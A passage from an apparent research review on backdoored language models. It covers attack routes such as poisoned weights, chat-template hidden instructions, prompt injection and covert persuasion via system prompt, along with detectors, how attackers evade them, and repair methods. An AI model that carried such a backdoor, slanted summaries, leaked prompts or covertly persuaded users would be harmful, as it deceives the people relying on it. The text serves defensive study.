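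However, a model's weights don't record why it learned something. To prove sabotage, investigators would need other evidence, such as poisoned training examples, internal messages or a developer's confession. Even then they might disagree about what to call it, because developers use the same training methods to make models refuse dangerous requests. Semgrep similarly says that users may disagree about whether a model has been poisoned or has an alignment problem.

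Press coverage can make the behaviour sound more deliberate than the evidence supports. Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) reports CrowdStrike's finding accurately, but its title suggests political obedience. Incident lists can also mislead. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classes an earlier CrowdStrike experiment as an AI incident because the flawed code could do harm, whether or not anyone meant it to. The AI Incident Database includes PoisonGPT, a staged demonstration. Counting such entries as attacks would greatly overstate how many have occurred.

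### Why bother with a backdoor?

A sceptic might explain the lack of known attacks by pointing out that there are easier ways to get the same result.

A company that runs a chatbot can slant it by editing the system prompt. Public chatbots have promoted political claims. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite this as a blatant example of what a company could do more subtly by changing its prompts or training.

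Outsiders can publish false text and wait for chatbots to pick it up. aiflow (2026) summarises an article in The Register about a security engineer who spent $12 and made a single edit to Wikipedia. Several chatbots then confidently repeated an invented claim about the card game 6 Nimmt. This cost less than any of the backdoors above and didn't require anyone to download a model. Prompt injection is also cheap, and it can outlast a single conversation if the injected text gets into an agent's stored notes.

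An attacker who distributes a model may not need to change its weights. Many models come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the format the model expects. It runs every time the model answers, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* shows that an attacker can alter the template to add hidden instructions under conditions the attacker chooses. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests of this attack on 18 open models, carried out with a researcher from Fujitsu. NHI Mgmt Group's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk* reports that the altered templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. This drop doesn't show whether an attacker could make the model give a particular false answer.

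| Method | What the attacker needs | Who is affected | Where the owner could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Control of the application | All its users | In the prompt |
| Prompt injection | A document or web page that the model will read | Users whose model reads it | In that document or page |
| Publishing false text | Somewhere to publish | Users of any model that finds and believes the text | In the model's sources |
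| Altering the chat template | A model that others download | Anyone who runs that copy | In the template file |
| Backdoor in the weights | Access to training data, or a model that others download | Anyone who activates the trigger in that model or its descendants | In no readable text |

The last row contains the main reply to the sceptic. A backdoor can reach organisations whose prompts and documents the attacker has no access to, including those that run a model on their own machines for safety. It also leaves no malicious instruction to find, so an editor who sees a suspicious summary can check the article and the system prompt, find nothing wrong and conclude that the model made an ordinary mistake.

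People already download altered models in large numbers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from the originals, so finding that a model's weights had changed wouldn't alert anyone to a backdoor.

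This reply is strongest for theft by coding agents, where one success may be enough and the trigger can be rare. It is weaker for slanted text, because a slant has to reach many people to be worth much, and that gives more people a chance to notice it. The slant also weakens when other models learn from the backdoored one. An attacker who wants to change public opinion of Tarnbeck Lines would probably do better to publish false articles. A backdoor makes more sense against a single organisation, such as a bank that uses a downloaded model to summarise news about the companies it lends to.

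### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The harm from slanted text also depends on whether it changes anyone's mind. In most experiments on this, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. Velez and colleagues instead studied what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use.

Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, in three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a system prompt telling it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that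 openly argued against their view.

| Change in the intended direction | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Position on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

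The 95% confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on such a vote could be zero. The combined result of all three survey questions is barely distinguishable from zero.

One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject partly because it connects easily with everyday talk about work and money. Conversations about abortion, by contrast, made up only 0.04% of the total.

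Low exposure can't be the whole explanation. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument received it more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

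The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the others during the experiment. Velez and colleagues argue that the risk of losing customers would discourage companies from manipulating their users. That risk wouldn't deter an outsider who had poisoned the company's model, because the company would lose the customers.

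### From chatbots to summaries

The system prompt in this experiment steered the chatbot much as virtual prompt injection would. The result therefore suggests that backdoors slanting a chatbot's output would have little effect on public opinion, at least through occasional remarks on a political subject. The effect might be even smaller in practice, because this chatbot argued against whatever opinion each user held, whereas the backdoors in the earlier experiments slant a topic the same way for everybody, including people who already agree.

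A person who asks for a summary of an article about Tarnbeck Lines has already chosen the subject, so a backdoor that slants summaries doesn't depend on the subject coming up naturally. The slanted summary may also be all that person ever reads about it.

Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to this situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign and nearly half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, an effect of 0.101 remained. People who want to discuss a topic and get a slanted account of it may therefore be easier to influence than the one-point result suggests. However, this test still used conversation, so the chatbot could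 respond to participants' doubts.

Readers of a spun summary don't converse with the model, but that may not protect them much. In a study of AI-written political persuasion, Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that interactive or personally tailored messages were much more persuasive than one generic message. But those messages were written to persuade. A spun summary has to stay close to its article, and about a third of the spun news summaries weren't positive.

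How far people's opinions move also depends on the subject. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* describes experiments in which a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved people by about 12% of the scale, three times as far. Most voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and fewer had thought much about basic income. Opinions of a little-known ferry company might be even easier to change, which would make backdoors more useful for commercial deception than for elections.

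The possible harm from a slanted summary therefore ranges widely. If 100,000 people read one and it had the same effect as the covert campaign, about 1,000 would change sides, though the confidence interval allows anything from none to 3,700. If it had the same effect as an open conversation, 21,000 would. None of these experiments tested summaries, so they can't show which figure is closer, and none measured whether people later voted, bought or invested differently.

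They also provide little evidence about factual substitution. A reader may accept a false figure, such as the number of damaged ferries, without questioning it, whereas an argument has to be convincing. A single false figure could matter a great deal to a lender or a patient, even if the average reader soon forgot it. It is also easier to disprove than a slant, if someone checks the article. Leaks don't depend on persuasion, because a thief can use a stolen password whatever the user believes.

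## Can a poisoned model be detected before it is used?

A tester has a good chance of finding a backdoor that makes a model write the same text whenever a particular phrase appears. Backdoors that slant or falsify text are much harder to find. Nobody appears to have tested any of the detectors below on a backdoor that leaks prompts.

A tester's options depend on what they can access. A customer of a hosted model can only send it queries, while someone who downloads a model can also inspect its weights. A developer who trains the model can inspect the training data as well.

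### Why detectors for classifiers don't work on free text

Trigger inversion is a standard way to test a classifier for backdoors. For each label, the tester searches for a short piece of text that makes the classifier assign that label to almost any input. If such a text exists, it is probably a trigger. A sentiment classifier needs only two searches, one for "positive" and one for "negative".

With a language model, the tester doesn't know which output to search for. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, point out that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 3 × 10³¹ (32,000⁷) different seven-token texts. They adapted five search methods to look for the trigger and the output at the same time, but the average ROC-AUC was only 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned model higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

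Other detectors make small changes to an input and check for a sudden change of label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that these methods need each input to have a single, easily determined correct label, which an article to be summarised doesn't have.

In 2023, Sun, Li and colleagues proposed an early defence for generated text in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*. They worked on translation and dialogue, and checked individual inputs instead of whole models. One method deletes a word from the input and measures how much the meaning of the output changes. If deleting one word turns an insult into a polite answer, that word is probably a trigger.

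But clean models also change their answers for no good reason. When the researchers asked a dialogue model for its name in two slightly different ways, it answered "David" once and "John" once. They therefore trained another model to work backwards and estimate how probable the input is, given the output. If x and y are the original input and output, and x′ and y′ are the altered ones, the score is:

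score = |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| ÷ length of x

The score stays low for "David" and "John" because they are equally good evidence that somebody asked for a name, but it rises for an insult that could follow almost any remark, since that gives little information about the input.

Sun and colleagues report that this worked against every type of trigger they tried, but the poisoned replies in their dialogue tests contained racist or sexist words. A slanted summary still describes its article, so the backward model would probably assign the article about the same probability as before, and one wrong number would make even less difference. A leaked system prompt in place of a summary should be much easier to detect.

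### Testing a list of names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed a test for slanted summaries that needs only queries. It is a form of differential testing:

1. Make a list of names that might be triggers. They used 40 companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue.
2. Put one of the names into every article in a test set, and have the model summarise each article with and without it.
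3. Turn each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the two versions.
4. Average the distances for that name, then repeat the process for the other names.
5. Look for a name with an unusually large average.

For the last step, let M be the median of the 40 averages. Let MAD be the median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between an average and M. Each name then gets an anomaly index:

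anomaly index = (average for the name − M) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

A name with an index above 2.24 is suspicious. Suppose M is 0.50 and MAD is 0.02. A name with an average of 0.55 has an index of 1.7, which is below the threshold, but a name with an average of 0.60 has an index of 3.4 and is suspicious. Medians work well here because one name with an extreme average barely changes them.

The test correctly identified the trigger, the name "Twitter", in three summarisers with different spins. "Facebook" also had a high index, probably because the model represents the two names similarly. This false alarm does little harm, since the model was poisoned and the tester would reject it anyway.

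False alarms on clean models would be a bigger problem. If the averages for harmless names follow a normal distribution, about one name in 80 will exceed the 2.24 threshold by chance. With 40 names, roughly 40% of clean models would have at least one name above the threshold, and with 500 names nearly all would. A longer list therefore needs a higher threshold. Tests on three poisoned models can't measure how serious the false alarms would be in practice.

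The tester also has to think of the right name. A list of Fortune 500 companies, for example, would not include Tarnbeck Lines, the invented ferry company. A news site could take names from its own archive, but checking 10,000 names on 1,000 articles would require ten million summaries.

An attacker could try to avoid detection by keeping triggered summaries close to ordinary ones, but in the spinning experiments this removed most of the slant.

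The test should be less sensitive to factual substitution, because changing "two" to "nine" barely alters a summary's meaning. It would probably detect a leaked prompt, but only if the trigger was on the list. An attacker who plans to type the trigger has no reason to choose a company's name, and a list of words can't include a trigger based on length.

### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a method that needs no list. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used its answer as the next prompt and repeated this up to ten times. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and so eventually contain a trigger.

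They poisoned six open models, with 3 billion to 15 billion weights, using 11 kinds of attack. They then started one chain from each of 20 prompts per model and found backdoors in five of the six models. Of the 120 chains, 23 (19.2%) succeeded, compared with one success in 120 attempts at repeating the same prompt. If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance, 20 chains would find a backdoor 98.6% of the time. No chain found the sixth model's backdoor, so the chance evidently varies a great deal between models.

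Two of the 25 alarms were false, a precision of 92%. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries, while still finding all five models.

The method requires few resources, but the tester has to recognise the bad output. Hasan and Hossain made this easy by training the models to write explicit malicious strings. A chain might well produce a flattering paragraph about Tarnbeck Lines without anyone noticing, and a false number would be even harder to recognise because there would be no source article to check it against.

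### Changing an article's opening sentences

Summarisers rely heavily on the first few sentences of an article. Thota and Nilizadeh use this to test models whose training data they can't see. They reword the opening sentences slightly without changing the meaning, then check whether the summary stops drawing on those sentences. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the test detected every poisoned model with no false alarms, and still detected 95% to 98% when attackers knew about the defence.

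The poisoning in these models worked without a trigger. A backdoored summariser should summarise ordinary articles much as a clean one does, so the same test might not detect it. Planting a backdoor could still make a model more fragile in general, but these results don't show whether it does.

### Checking messages as they arrive

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAT, a method that checks each message sent to a model already in use. BEAT targets backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. It combines the user's message with a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model stops refusing, the message probably contains a trigger.

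A tester can do this without seeing the model's internal probabilities, by sampling several replies and comparing their first few words with the usual refusals. Across eight attacks and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, this method's average ROC-AUC was above 0.996. But a backdoor that slants summaries, changes facts or leaks prompts need not change what the model refuses, so this signal would be missing.

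### Searching for the planted text

Shen and colleagues search for the planted output rather than the trigger. A model poisoned to produce one fixed text learns to predict each word of that text from the words before it. This association partly remains when the trigger is absent, so if a tester starts an answer with the text's first word, the model tends to continue with the rest.

The BAIT scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. At each step, it averages the probability of the next token over all the prompts. A clean model's answer depends on the question, so no long text should stay highly probable across 20 unrelated questions. A text's Q-score is the average of these probabilities along the text, and BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

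With only 20 prompts, the word with the highest average probability can be the wrong one. One planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When several words have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks which word would follow each one. The most probable next word after "are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

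Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models, clean and poisoned, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. BAIT needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, not the model's weights. In a test on three poisoned models that OpenAI hosts, it used only the 20 most probable tokens, flagged all three models and recovered the exact planted text from two. The third had been poisoned to say that a political candidate called "Micheal" was the best, but the recovered text said that "Micheal's impeachment" was the best. A high score can therefore reveal a backdoor even if the recovered text is wrong.

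An attacker who knew how BAIT worked could get below its detection threshold, but had to tamper with 40% of the training data. The model's performance on ordinary tasks fell to 67% of its original level, and the model produced the planted text for 9% of prompts that lacked the trigger.

BAIT is poorly suited to detecting backdoors that slant text, insert false facts or leak prompts, because it mainly looks for one fixed text, and these backdoors produce outputs that vary with the input.

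### Recovering a trigger from what the model has memorised

Malware scanners can't find a backdoor in a model's weights because there is no malicious code to find, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

The company's researchers have built a different kind of scanner for backdoored models, based on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The researchers gave poisoned models only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let them continue the text. The models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and did so more exactly than with clean examples.

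The scanner collects 510 such outputs using different settings, then looks for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It puts each fragment before a few ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model's attention links the question to the fragment only weakly, as if it were processing the fragment separately.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
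- The answer differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

The scanner runs a final test of the model's behaviour on the ten best candidates. For a fixed output, it checks whether answers to different questions have become much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs has at least doubled.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that writes a fixed hateful sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that writes insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

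Detection is easier because the tester doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-output models. ICLScan checks how readily a model learns a second, dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the tester has to know what behaviour to look for.

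| Model | Poisoned models | Found by BAIT | Found by ICLScan | Found by the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Didn't finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival detectors did worse than their inventors had reported. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12. Still, detectors seem to do best on models their own inventors chose, and this may also be true of the new scanner.

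The scanner has two weaknesses in detecting slanted text. Its final test looks for similar answers, but flattering summaries of different articles don't resemble one another. The researchers suggest that others could design new scores, so a tester could replace this test with one for sentiment. The trigger is a harder problem, because the scanner is meant for fixed phrases and a topic can come up in many different words.

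*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines this problem using a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested random sampling, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that such sampling can miss a topic trigger.

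Prompt leaks might be easier to find. If the tester used the same system prompt with every question, a leaking model would give nearly the same answer each time, and the final test checks for that repetition. The scanner would still have to recover the trigger first, and a trigger based on length has no phrase to recover.

### When the tester knows what to look for

A tester may know which behaviour to look for, such as hostility to one politician, but not what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues tried to find triggers in this situation in their *ToxScreen* models. The simplest method worked best. It inserts tokens one at a time into about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often they produce the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated methods never found it.

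This task was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each token at the position used in training. A high rank can also mean very little, since in one model 97% of the random tokens caused the misbehaviour too.

Hughes and colleagues consider the slant against a famous businessman their stealthiest attack, because a search through single tokens can't find it and a tester would have to suspect the right person. They also noticed that models with planted slants scored up to 10% higher than clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while scores on other tests hardly changed. A tester who looked only for a drop would miss this. The comparison also requires a clean version of the same model, which Hughes and colleagues assume isn't available.

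In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe how they examined a model's internal activity to search for triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They knew what the backdoor did and looked for the circumstances that set it off. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning has taught the model to react to one word, the resulting changes to the weights that first process that word should affect it unusually strongly.

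Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted version, and let x be the list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the model. The size of ΔW·x shows how strongly the change acts on that token. This figure is almost useless alone, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual value in a small set of clean fine-tuned models:

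z = (size of ΔW·x − average size in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The method reports the token with the highest z, leaving out punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters. That token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. One of the models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so this is very unlikely to be luck. The method raised no false alarms on six clean models.

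These backdoors made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city, so the false output changed with each question. This is closer to factual substitution than the fixed sentences that backdoors produce in most other tests. The method doesn't depend on the output, so it might also find triggers for slants and leaks. But all the triggers were fixed phrases at the start of a question. A trigger that is a company's name could be harder to isolate, because fine-tuning an unpoisoned model on shipping news would also change how it processes the names of ferry companies.

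Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. One of Khilar's own attacks reduced the recovery rate to 0 of 16. Another reduced it to 0 of 2 at every setting, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

The models were also small, with well under a billion weights. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Some backdoors may be impossible to detect. Cryptographers have proved that, in some simple kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. An attacker who can only poison the data may not be able to do this. Khilar cites an argument that a tester with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples.

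### Inspecting the training data

A developer with the training data can look for poisoned examples directly. Thota and Nilizadeh expected these examples to have an unusually strong effect on a summariser, since they have to override what the model learns from clean examples. They measured this effect with influence scores, which estimate how much the model's error on one article would change if a particular training example were given more weight.

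Every training example pushes the weights in some direction. If g is the push from a training example and v is the push from a separate test article, then:

influence = −v · H⁻¹ · g

Counting the example more heavily in training reduces the error on the article if the two pushes point in the same direction, and increases it if they point in opposite directions. H adjusts for how sharply the total training error rises when different weights change. Calculating H exactly would take far too long, so the researchers use an approximation that takes less than an hour on one graphics card for a model with 400 million weights.

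The method averages the scores over 1,000 clean articles and keeps the training examples with the strongest effects, in either direction. It then checks these for reversed sentiment, toxic language, false facts or biased descriptions of demographic groups. Across nine models and six datasets, 85% to 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. These figures don't account for poisoned examples that the method missed.

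If a developer has no clean articles, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest using training examples with low influence instead. This is risky if an attacker has designed the poison to be less influential, because some of it could end up in the supposedly clean set.

This method is more directly relevant to false summaries than the others, because the researchers tested it on summaries with one altered fact. But their poisoned examples had no trigger, and the scores measure each example's effect on summaries of ordinary articles, which a backdoor is designed not to affect. If none of the 1,000 articles mentions Tarnbeck Lines, the poisoned examples about the company might not stand out. The developer could add articles about companies an attacker might target, but would then need a list of names again.

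## Can a backdoor be removed, or its damage limited?

A developer who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but training a new one is expensive and another downloaded model may be no safer. Further fine-tuning on clean data is cheap, but the backdoor often remains because clean data don't contain the trigger. In many recent repair methods, the developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors use the same parts of the model, this training should weaken the unknown one too.

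### Simulating the unknown trigger

An early version of this idea imitated the attacker's trigger instead of planting a new one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, began with the easy case, in which the developer knows the trigger. The developer adds it to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers. If the trigger is unknown, the developer looks for a substitute:

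1. Freeze the model's weights and put a few adjustable embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) before ordinary prompts.
2. Adjust these embeddings until the model produces the attacker's text. They now act like the trigger, though they match no real words.
3. Freeze the embeddings and train the model to answer normally when they are present.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models with a backdoor that put a fixed insult before the answer. The attack success rate fell from about 100% to at most 0.34%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 94.9% or more. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. On a set of difficult science questions, results ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 5.4.

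The developer must know at least the first token of the attacker's text. Li and colleagues think this is realistic because an attacker's aim, such as negative comments about Joe Biden, should be obvious from the output. But Yan and colleagues found that kind of bias hard to identify, and slanted answers needn't begin with the same word. The method may suit prompt leaks better, since developers know how their own system prompts begin, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

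### Drawing backdoors together

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not require knowing any of the attacker's output. The developer plants two backdoors that produce the same harmless sentence and adds a training penalty that makes the model represent their triggers similarly in its final layer. Lin and colleagues found that the model then represented the attacker's trigger similarly too, and tended to respond to it with the harmless sentence. Finally, the developer trains the model to answer properly when either planted trigger appears.

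To check whether the attacker's backdoor and the planted ones shared parts of the model, the researchers disabled individual attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use. Before the planting, disabling one head in the most important layer cut the attacker's success rate by about 40% on average. Afterwards, it cut the rate by about 94%, which suggests that the attacker's backdoor had come to depend on the same few components as the planted ones.

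The table gives averages over three kinds of trigger: a word, a phrase and a paragraph.

| Model | Attack success before repair | After ordinary fine-tuning | After planting and removal | Clean accuracy before and after planting and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% | 93.5% and 94.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 95.1% and 95.4% |
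| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% | 94.3% and 94.4% |

The models in this test only labeled the sentiment of short texts, so the results are weak evidence about summaries. Another test used longer answers, in which the model began by refusing a harmful request and then obeyed it. The repair cut the attack's success rate from 96% or more to zero on two models. However, the test had only 26 cases, and two older methods did equally well on one of the models.

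### Planting triggers during fine-tuning

A developer can also plant known triggers while training on data that may already be poisoned. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used four triggers, each paired with its own string of random words, and put each trigger into 1% of the training examples. In the resulting model, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words, and the planted triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour.

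A second round of training then removes the planted backdoors, using 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. Let x be an instruction, y its proper answer, x′ the same instruction with a planted trigger, and r the random words. In simplified notation, training minimises:

loss = error(x, y) − 0.1 × log σ(P(y | x′) ÷ P(r | x′))

The first term preserves the model's ordinary answers. When the trigger is present, the second term lowers the loss as the proper answer becomes more probable than the random words. The function σ keeps this term from growing without limit.

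Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the training data with one of two backdoors. One made the model refuse to answer, and the other made it answer correctly but rudely. The rude answers are closer to a change of tone than the outputs in most repair tests, though readers would notice abuse far sooner than flattery. The triggers were a rare token, an unrelated sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. On the two larger models, the backdoors' success rates fell from between 36% and 96% to under 4%. In a separate test with an ordinary opening phrase as the trigger, rude answers fell from 83.5% to zero and refusals from 89.4% to 1.4%.

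The repaired models lost more ability than the results above show. A Qwen 3 model with 8 billion weights that was never trained on poisoned data answered 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly, while the repaired versions answered between 76.6% and 88.9%. Kim and Lee report a loss of less than 7% because they emphasise the comparison with the poisoned models, which had already lost some ability.

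They also checked whether the repaired model gave good answers when the attacker's trigger was present. A smaller Qwen model answered 69% to 79% of triggered instructions correctly, close to the 76% to 79% without the trigger, so the repair did more than change the wording of bad answers.

The method depends heavily on the number of planted triggers. In tests of rude answers on the smaller Qwen model, four triggers reduced every attack's success rate to 0.5% or less, but with six the rates were between 38.5% and 97.2%. The attack with a rare token worked only 7.3% of the time with no defence, but 78.9% with six planted triggers. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned a general rule to give an odd answer to any odd prompt. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could not easily discover that the repair had made the backdoor stronger.

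### Giving the planted backdoor the attacker's aim

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, chose a planted backdoor that does the same thing as the unknown one. They first measured how a trigger changes a model's internal activity. If h(x) is the list of numbers inside one layer for prompt x, the effect of trigger t is:

change(t) = average over prompts of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

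They then compared the directions of these changes for different triggers, using a score where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, backdoors with the same aim and trigger type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Those with the same aim but different trigger types, such as a word and a writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

To repair the model, the developer fine-tunes it first on 200 examples in which a known trigger produces the bad behaviour, then on 200 in which the same trigger produces a good answer. In the main test, on harmful requests, the first step also included examples of proper refusals. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

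| Unknown backdoor | Planted backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys harmful requests | Obeys harmful requests | 55–93% | 0–7% |
| Begins with a fixed insult | Begins with a fixed insult | 96–100% | 0–3% |
| Obeys harmful requests | Begins with a fixed insult | 80–83% | 48–84% |

The repair may partly work by making the model refuse harmful requests in general, since the repaired model also refused more of them without a trigger. But training on refusals alone left success rates of 24% to 88%, so the planted backdoor must also have contributed.

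A test on mathematical problems is more relevant to backdoors that insert false facts, because the false answer changes with each question. Before the repair, three models answered correctly at most 2% of the time when the trigger was present. After the repair, they answered correctly 46% to 77.5% of the time with the trigger, about as often as without it. But Mistral's accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 53.5% to 45.5%. When Iwahana and colleagues repaired a finished model in the main test, Mistral's score for general conversation also fell, from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. The other two models' scores changed little.

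As the last row of the table shows, the method's main weakness is that the backdoor largely survives if the developer guesses the wrong aim. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different aims, but point out that a model that writes free text has practically unlimited ways to misbehave. Prompt leaks might be manageable, since a developer could plant a backdoor that repeats the system prompt. A slant would be harder, because the developer might have to guess both the subject and whether the attacker wants praise or criticism. Iwahana and colleagues did not test either case, or an attacker who designs a backdoor to affect the model differently from the planted one.

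Results from one study may not carry over to another. An older method, fine-mixing, replaces part of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes the mixture. It reduced the backdoors' success rate to zero in the main tests by Li and colleagues and to averages of 9% to 27% in those by Lin and colleagues. In Kim and Lee's tests, some backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time after fine-mixing. The newer methods might also do worse on attacks their inventors didn't choose.

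### If the developer can find the trigger

Diffusion language models start with a blank answer and fill in several words at once, in any order. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use this ability to find triggers. The method hides each word of a prompt in turn, then measures how much the predicted answer changes and how well the hidden word can be predicted from the words around it. A word that strongly affects the answer but fits its context badly is probably a trigger.

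One way to remove the backdoor is to train the model to make the same predictions when the trigger is present as a frozen copy of the model makes without it. Across two kinds of attack and four models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5.

This repair doesn't require the developer to know what the attacker wanted, because the model's own untriggered answers show how it should behave. It might therefore also remove a prompt leak or a slant, though the main experiments didn't include leaks. Finding the trigger is difficult. This method could easily overlook a ferry company's name, because the name fits naturally into an article about the company and ought to affect the summary.

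### Unlearning poisoned examples

A developer who still has the training data can try to reverse the effect of the poisoned examples. Thota and Nilizadeh find suspicious examples with influence scores, then use gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse:

new weights = old weights + α × (direction that increases the error on the suspicious examples)

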